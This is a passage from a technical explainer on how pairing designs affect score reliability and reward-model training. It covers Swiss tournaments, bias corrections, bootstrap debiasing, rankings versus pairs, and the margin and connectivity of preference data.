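The simulation used 100 items whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2. Each item was compared once in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 1,000 comparisons, and items were paired either randomly or by the Swiss system. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each pairing rule with each of three distributions of true scores. The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

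Hamilton and Tawn then fitted the scores with four different corrections, all of which keep the scores finite:

- The win-rate correction, the usual choice in comparative judgement, is the fix described earlier that counts seven wins out of seven as 6.7.
- The whole-field correction also adjusts an item's number of wins, but according to its predicted chance of beating all the other items, not its actual win rate.
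- The dummy-item correction adds an imaginary average item, against which every real item gets a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss.
- Firth's correction is a general statistical method from 1993 for reducing bias in fitted models.

All four corrections worked well with random pairs. With Swiss pairing, they all left the best items' scores too high and the worst items' scores too low, but the whole-field correction did much better than the others. Its scores had about the right standard deviation overall.

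The formulas help to explain why:

win-rate correction = 0.3 × (1 − 2 × win rate)

whole-field correction = 0.3 × (1 − 2 × average predicted chance of beating each other item)

Suppose a strong response wins only 12 of 20 comparisons because the Swiss system keeps pairing it with strong opponents. Its win rate is 60%, so the win-rate correction removes only 0.06 of a win. If the model predicts that the response would beat the others 95% of the time on average, the whole-field correction removes 0.27 of a win.

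Hamilton and Tawn also applied the corrections to Bramley and Vitello's essay data. The table shows the standard deviation of the resulting scores. The combined data have the most judgements per essay and depend least on the choice of correction, so they are the best guide to the true spread.

| Correction | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | Not finite | 1.52 |
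| Firth's | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Win-rate | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy-item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Whole-field, strength 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Whole-field, strength 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The whole-field correction came closest again, but it needed a strength of 0.5 to correct the adaptive scores, which shrank the random-pair scores too much. A developer can't know the right strength in advance.

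Their preferred solution is a bootstrap, which uses simulated tournaments to measure the stretching and then removes it. The developer fits the scores as usual and treats them as the truth. A computer then simulates new tournaments with the same first-round pairs and the same pairing rule, and fits scores to each one. The average overshoot gives the correction:

corrected score = original score − (average simulated score − original score)

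If a response has an original score of 3 and averages 3.8 in the simulations, its corrected score is 2.2. With 40 simulated tournaments for each correction, the bootstrap removed nearly all the bias under Swiss pairing and substantially reduced the average error. It worked well with each of the four corrections Hamilton and Tawn started with.

The method requires knowing the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn couldn't use it on the essay data because the details of the adaptive algorithm were unavailable, so their evidence for it comes only from simulated raters. The method also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices, and that assumption may be wrong for an AI judge with position bias or circular preferences.

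### Checking preference data with random pairs

Reliability is just as easy to misread when the items are responses to a prompt. Without ties, a three-round Swiss tournament among eight responses always produces the same set of win totals, whether the responses differ greatly or are identical. The totals therefore can't show whether the raters detected any real difference.

A developer can check the fitted scores by collecting comparisons on random pairs, chosen in advance and left out of the fit, and testing whether the higher-scored responses win as often as the scores predict. One such pair for each of 10,000 prompts is enough to measure the overall win rate to within about one percentage point.

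Stretched scores lead to overconfident predictions. With the usual win-rate correction, the adaptive essay scores had 2.6 times the spread of the combined ones. If scores from preference data were stretched by the same factor, a true difference of 1 would be measured as 2.6. The model would predict that the favorite wins 93% of the time, when it actually wins 73%. The developer could shrink all the score differences by a common factor until the predictions matched the results.

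Splitting the raters into two groups after the tournament is a weaker check, because both groups' early judgements affected which pairs everyone saw later. Verhavert and colleagues raise a similar concern even about software that uses past pairs only to avoid repeats. Two independent groups would each need their own tournament, which would double the number of comparisons.

If the same AI judge labels the held-out pairs, the check can't detect that judge's consistent errors, so human raters should label some of those pairs.

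Developers should also include some random pairs in every round and use them when fitting the scores. These pairs give a lucky response a chance to lose to an ordinary one. Random pairs at the start are probably not enough, since the adaptive scheme in the essay study moved gradually from random to closely matched pairs and still produced scores that were too spread out. If random pairs are half as informative as matched ones, making 10% of the comparisons random loses only 5% of the information. None of these studies tested what share works best.

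The reliability figure from adaptive pairs is a poor guide to when to stop collecting data. It is most inflated in the early rounds, when stopping would save the most money. Checking it repeatedly also raises the risk of stopping on a figure that is high by chance. It is safer to fix the number of rounds in advance or to base the decision on the held-out pairs.

Stretching the scores matters less to a developer who only needs a ranking, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. But Hamilton and Tawn warn that the bias can also affect the order, and a developer relying on an inflated reliability figure could still stop collecting data too soon.

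### A Swiss ranking without a reliability check

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a Swiss result without such a check. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, to judge 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Elo ratings from 1,160 random comparisons had a correlation of 0.410 with human reviewers' scores. The results of an eight-round Swiss tournament had a correlation of only 0.080, which could easily be due to chance.

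Swiss pairing may not have caused the poor result. When Huang and Zhou repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, the correlations were 0.142 for Elo and 0.113 for Swiss. On the smaller set, two other AI judges did slightly better with Swiss pairing than with Elo, although none of those correlations was above 0.14. Huang and Zhou suggest that the tournament may have been too short or may have split the papers into local clusters. Scoring by wins and losses also caused many ties, since the 11,513 papers received only 23 different scores.

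They checked how stable the Elo ratings were by comparing ratings based on 15 and 25 comparisons per paper. The correlation was 0.811, which probably overstates the stability because the 25 comparisons included the 15. They report that they had no such check for the Swiss tournament.

The 1,160 random comparisons could have helped explain the low correlation. If the Swiss scores had predicted the AI judge's choices on those pairs, the low correlation would mostly reflect disagreement between the AI judge and the human reviewers. If not, the problem would lie in the pairing, the scoring or the judge's own inconsistency. But Huang and Zhou kept only the final ratings, not the individual verdicts, so this test would require new judgements.

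## Which comparisons train a better reward model?

Suppose raters rank eight answers to a question about baking bread, and the most accurate answers are also the longest. A reward model trained on this ranking could learn to reward either accuracy or length. Repeating the comparisons would make the ranking more reliable but wouldn't show which one the raters preferred. A comparison on another prompt could show this if the more accurate answer were shorter.

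The limit is easiest to see in a simple reward model that scores each response as a weighted sum of its features, with learned weights. Sun and colleagues compare this to predicting a new sports team's strength from its players and funding. Each comparison gives the model information only about the difference in features between two responses. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs, but at most seven of those differences are independent, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. One pair from each of 28 prompts can give 28 independent differences.

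A knockout's seven comparisons therefore cover every independent difference that such a model can learn from one prompt. The other 21 pairs in a full comparison reduce noise but add no new independent differences.

### Rankings or single pairs

Ziegler and colleagues trained on raters' picks of the best of four responses. Some later developers used rankings, and others used single pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers trained on every pair that a ranking implied. Four responses give six pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,000 training prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

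At first the developers shuffled all the pairs together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model then overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning that it matched the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model adjusted itself to the same text eight times. The developers fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example:

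loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of ln P(preferred response beats the other)

P is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the reward model's scores. Lambert explains that without the division, prompts with more responses would dominate training. A prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four. Grouping also saves computation, because the model scores each response once, instead of once for every pair it appears in.

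The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses aren't independent, so they provide only about as much information as 12 separate comparisons if the responses are evenly matched and raters follow the Plackett-Luce model.

Splitting a ranking into pairs also wastes a little of that information. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared splitting with fitting the whole ranking as a series of picks, each the best of the remaining responses. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the right weights as data increases, but the whole-ranking fit eventually has the smaller error. It also had the smaller error in simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, and the gap was larger for rankings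 of nine responses than for rankings of four.

The loss from splitting is probably modest. For evenly matched responses that each have a separate score, splitting raises the squared error by about 6% with four responses and 14% with nine.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected preferences in single pairs. Raters wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different versions of the model. Meta chose this method mainly to collect the widest variety of prompts. It gathered about 1.4 million comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy was still rising as more were added. But Meta left other ways of collecting preferences for future work, so its success doesn't show that single pairs are better than rankings.

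They also collected new comparisons every week, using responses from the latest models, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the responses change. This is another reason not to collect too many comparisons for one set of responses. By the time raters have compared every pair, the developer may be training a model that writes differently.

Newer pipelines often combine the two approaches. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), the most common method is to generate several responses to a prompt and have a person, a reward model or an AI judge pick the preferred and rejected ones. The developer then trains on one pair, the best response and either a random one or the worst. The T-pro 2.0 team instead kept every pair it could infer from a bracket.

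### The price of another prompt

Another comparison on an old prompt costs less than one on a new prompt, but it usually teaches the reward model less. Survey researchers face a similar choice when they decide how many people to interview in each household. If comparisons on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then c of them are worth:

independent comparisons = c / (1 + (c − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, six comparisons on one prompt are worth three on separate prompts. The table shows how much raters must read for each independent comparison. As in the earlier reading table, raters compare 75-token summaries of 500-token articles, or 500-word answers to 50-word prompts. One rater does all the comparisons for a prompt and sees two new responses each time. In the last column, writing a prompt counts as reading 1,000 words.

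| Comparisons per prompt | Summaries, tokens | Chatbot answers, words | Chatbot answers, rater writes the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 1,050 | 2,050 |
| 2 | 480 | 1,230 | 1,830 |
| 4 | 440 | 1,620 | 2,020 |
| 6 | 467 | 2,017 | 2,350 |

It is worth collecting about four comparisons per article when the articles are long and the summaries short, but only one per prompt when the prompts are short and the answers long, or two if raters have to write the prompts. These figures are based on an assumed ρ of 0.2, and the right value probably varies by task. If ρ were 0.5, two comparisons per article would be best.

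The two responses in a pair don't have to answer the same prompt, since a reward model scores each separately. Sun and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about how quality varies, raters would label pairs from different prompts correctly at least as often as pairs from the same prompt, because the differences in quality tend to be larger. In one of their examples, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly, rising to 84.3% if the variance in quality is ten times as large. But a person would have to read both prompts and decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about taxes. Generating more varied responses to one prompt, as Meta did by using different model versions, is a more natural way to get larger differences.

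### Margin and connectivity

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify two things that determine how easily a reward model learns. The first is the margin, the difference between the scores that two responses should get. The model still ranks the two responses correctly if its error in estimating this difference is smaller than the margin.

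The Llama 2 data show a similar pattern with human raters, who also marked how much better their chosen response was. The helpfulness reward model scored the chosen response higher on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better" and 60.9% of those marked "slightly better". When the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure, the figure fell to 54.7%, barely above chance. Part of the drop comes from the raters, who agreed with one another less on close pairs.

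Recording the strength of a preference may therefore get more from each comparison with little extra effort. Meta's developers trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between scores when the preference was stronger, which improved its accuracy on helpfulness. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that infers strength from response times. In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but real response times may be a less reliable clue to strength.

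The second factor is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter later. Imagine two reward models that give slightly different scores. Their disagreement about a pair is the difference between the score gaps they assign to it. Leaving aside a constant factor, the definition is:

connectivity = smallest possible value of (average squared disagreement on training pairs / average squared disagreement on test pairs)

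In the bread example, a model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length could agree on every training pair but disagree about other prompts. Connectivity would then be zero, and repeating those comparisons would not show which model was right. Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error, and this limit doubles when connectivity halves.

They tested the idea by training four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They then evaluated all four on the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, using another reward model to provide the correct answers.

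| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity, in ten-thousandths | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had smaller margins than the two datasets above it but did better, which fits the theory. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on similar data, so four datasets aren't enough to separate these effects.

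A simulation gave more direct evidence. Connectivity fell when the researchers made the rejected responses either very easy or very hard to tell from the chosen ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, though high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Pairing only closely matched responses could therefore hurt a reward model, even if each comparison is informative about the two responses in it.

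### Pairing the best response with another

In their study of best-of-n data, Pukdee and colleagues ask how many responses a developer should generate before choosing the best. Their theory assumes a perfect rater. It is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh random one, in which case the reward model learns:

score = ln(chance that the best of n is this response / chance of generating it) + constant

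This puts responses in the right order, but the gaps between scores depend on n. If there are many possible responses, the gap between responses A and B is about (n − 1) × ln(F_A / F_B), where F_A is the share of generated responses that are no better than A, and F_B is the same for B. The middle columns below apply this to a response better than 90% of the others and one better than 50%.

| Responses per prompt (n) | Gap in learned scores | Predicted win rate | Training pairs with both responses from the worse half |
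|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 64% | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 85% | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 98% | 1 in 256 |
| 16 | 8.8 | over 99.9% | 1 in 65,536 |

The margin widens as n grows, so the reward model can make larger errors without getting the order wrong. But connectivity falls, because the best of 16 responses is almost never mediocre. The last column applies to both best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairs, because in either case both responses come from the worse half only if all n do. With a large n, the reward model trains on almost no comparisons between two poor responses.

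The practical versions of the method are harder to analyze because the chosen response always beats the rejected one from the same set. Training can therefore keep widening the gap between their scores, and no finite scores fit best. To prevent this, Pukdee and colleagues limit how large the scores can get. They prove that the results then approach those of the simpler version as n grows. In the simpler version, the rejected response in a best-versus-worst pair is the worst of a separate set.

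The best set size (n) depends on how many training pairs the developer has. In a simulation with fresh random rejected responses, larger sets gave higher accuracy with few training pairs. From about 8,192 pairs onward, n = 2 did at least as well as any larger set, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8.

However, the simulation had only 16 prompts and the same 16 possible responses to each, which makes 1,920 possible comparisons. By the crossover, the training data contained more than four times that number. Real prompts and responses are far too varied for a dataset to cover them this thoroughly.

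The researchers then used real prompts from UltraFeedback, with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An existing reward model acted as the rater, so its choices contained no random errors. Training on 2,048 best-versus-random pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with n = 2. Smaller sets caught up as the number of pairs grew, but they never did better. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs did not cover all possible responses evenly.

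Best-versus-worst pairs worked better than best-versus-random pairs when data were scarce, and about equally well when data were plentiful. This result is useful for a developer whose raters already name both the best and the worst response.

### Counting the judgements behind each pair

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger number of responses, n, when preference labels are scarce. They argue that finding the best response adds little work because a simple tournament needs at most log2 n comparisons. But log2 n is the number of rounds, and a knockout takes n − 1 comparisons. With 16 responses, that is 15 comparisons over four rounds.

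This changes how to interpret the UltraFeedback result. Finding the best of 16 responses for 2,048 prompts takes 30,720 comparisons in knockout brackets, while the equally accurate dataset with n = 2 takes 8,192. A developer who pays for each comparison would spend almost four times as much on the sets of 16 and also have to generate twice as many responses.

A rater could instead pick the best of 16 in one task, which would reduce the number of tasks to 2,048. But raters would read 32,768 responses instead of 16,384, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice against asking people to compare more than seven options. A large n is therefore easiest to justify when the responses are quick to judge, as images are, or when an automatic scorer chooses.

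Keeping only one pair from each bracket would also waste most of the judgements. The winner of a 16-response bracket meets only four of its 15 rivals, so if it were paired with a random rival, the preference would usually be inferred rather than judged. Either way, 14 or 15 judged pairs would go unused. Training on all the judged pairs seems more sensible, but the UltraFeedback experiment did not test this.

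### Brackets, Swiss tournaments and full comparison

None of these studies compared reward models trained on knockout, Swiss and full-comparison data. Zhang and colleagues tested five designs, but they used the rankings to train a language model directly. We can only infer from margin and connectivity how the designs might differ.

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the developer trains only on judged pairs, every design should produce the same margins. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, training recovers the raters' true win rates for every pair in the data. The designs would then differ mainly in connectivity.

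For a fixed set of responses with separate scores, connectivity is proportional to the comparison network's Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard it is to split a network into weakly linked parts. The table applies this to the earlier examples with eight responses, with test pairs drawn evenly from all 28 possible pairs.

| Design | Training pairs | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 28 | 1.00 |
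| Two groups of four, compared across groups | 16 | 0.88 |
| Three-round Swiss | 12 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-8 pick, split into pairs | 7 | 0.50 |
| Knockout with inferred pairs | 12 | 0.29 |
| Knockout | 7 | 0.13 |

These figures are averages per pair, so a design doesn't score higher just for collecting more data. The knockout has the lowest connectivity because only the final links the two halves of the bracket. An error there shifts four responses relative to the other four. Adding inferred pairs more than doubles the knockout's connectivity, which may be one reason they helped in the T-pro 2.0 team's test. But they depend on the same seven judgements, so the real improvement is smaller than the table suggests. The table also overstates connectivity for the seven pairs from a single pick.

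Connectivity within one prompt matters less when a reward model learns from thousands of prompts. One randomly chosen pair per prompt leaves most responses to that prompt unconnected, but across many similar prompts, such pairs cover good, average and poor responses as evenly as full comparison does. This is a strong theoretical argument for single pairs, which need one comparison per prompt instead of 28.

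Knockouts produce more comparisons between good responses than between bad ones. With eight responses, a random draw and a perfect rater, 43% of the comparisons are between two responses from the better half, and 13% are between two from the worse half. With random pairs, both figures are 21%. A three-round Swiss tournament favors neither half, because losers play one another just as winners do.

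Zhu and colleagues suggest a different kind of adaptive pairing, in which the next pair would be the one whose difference in features is least covered by past comparisons. A Swiss tournament pairs answers only by their wins and losses, so it could keep pairing equally good answers that differ in ways already covered. The feature-based rule would suit reward-model training better in principle, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

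Whether including more good responses helps depends on what the reward model has to distinguish. Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix of responses in three kinds of data, then trained on 512 pairs, each matching the best response in a set of four with a random one from the same set. On safety data, including more low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Their explanation is that the learned gap between a harmful response and an acceptable one grows when more of the generated responses fall between them. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics and general requests.

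These experiments varied which responses the model generated, not how a tournament paired them, and an existing reward model made all the choices. Still, the safety result is a reason to be cautious about brackets. A developer who wants a reward model to recognize harmful answers should probably add some random pairs, so that poor responses don't disappear from the data after the first round.
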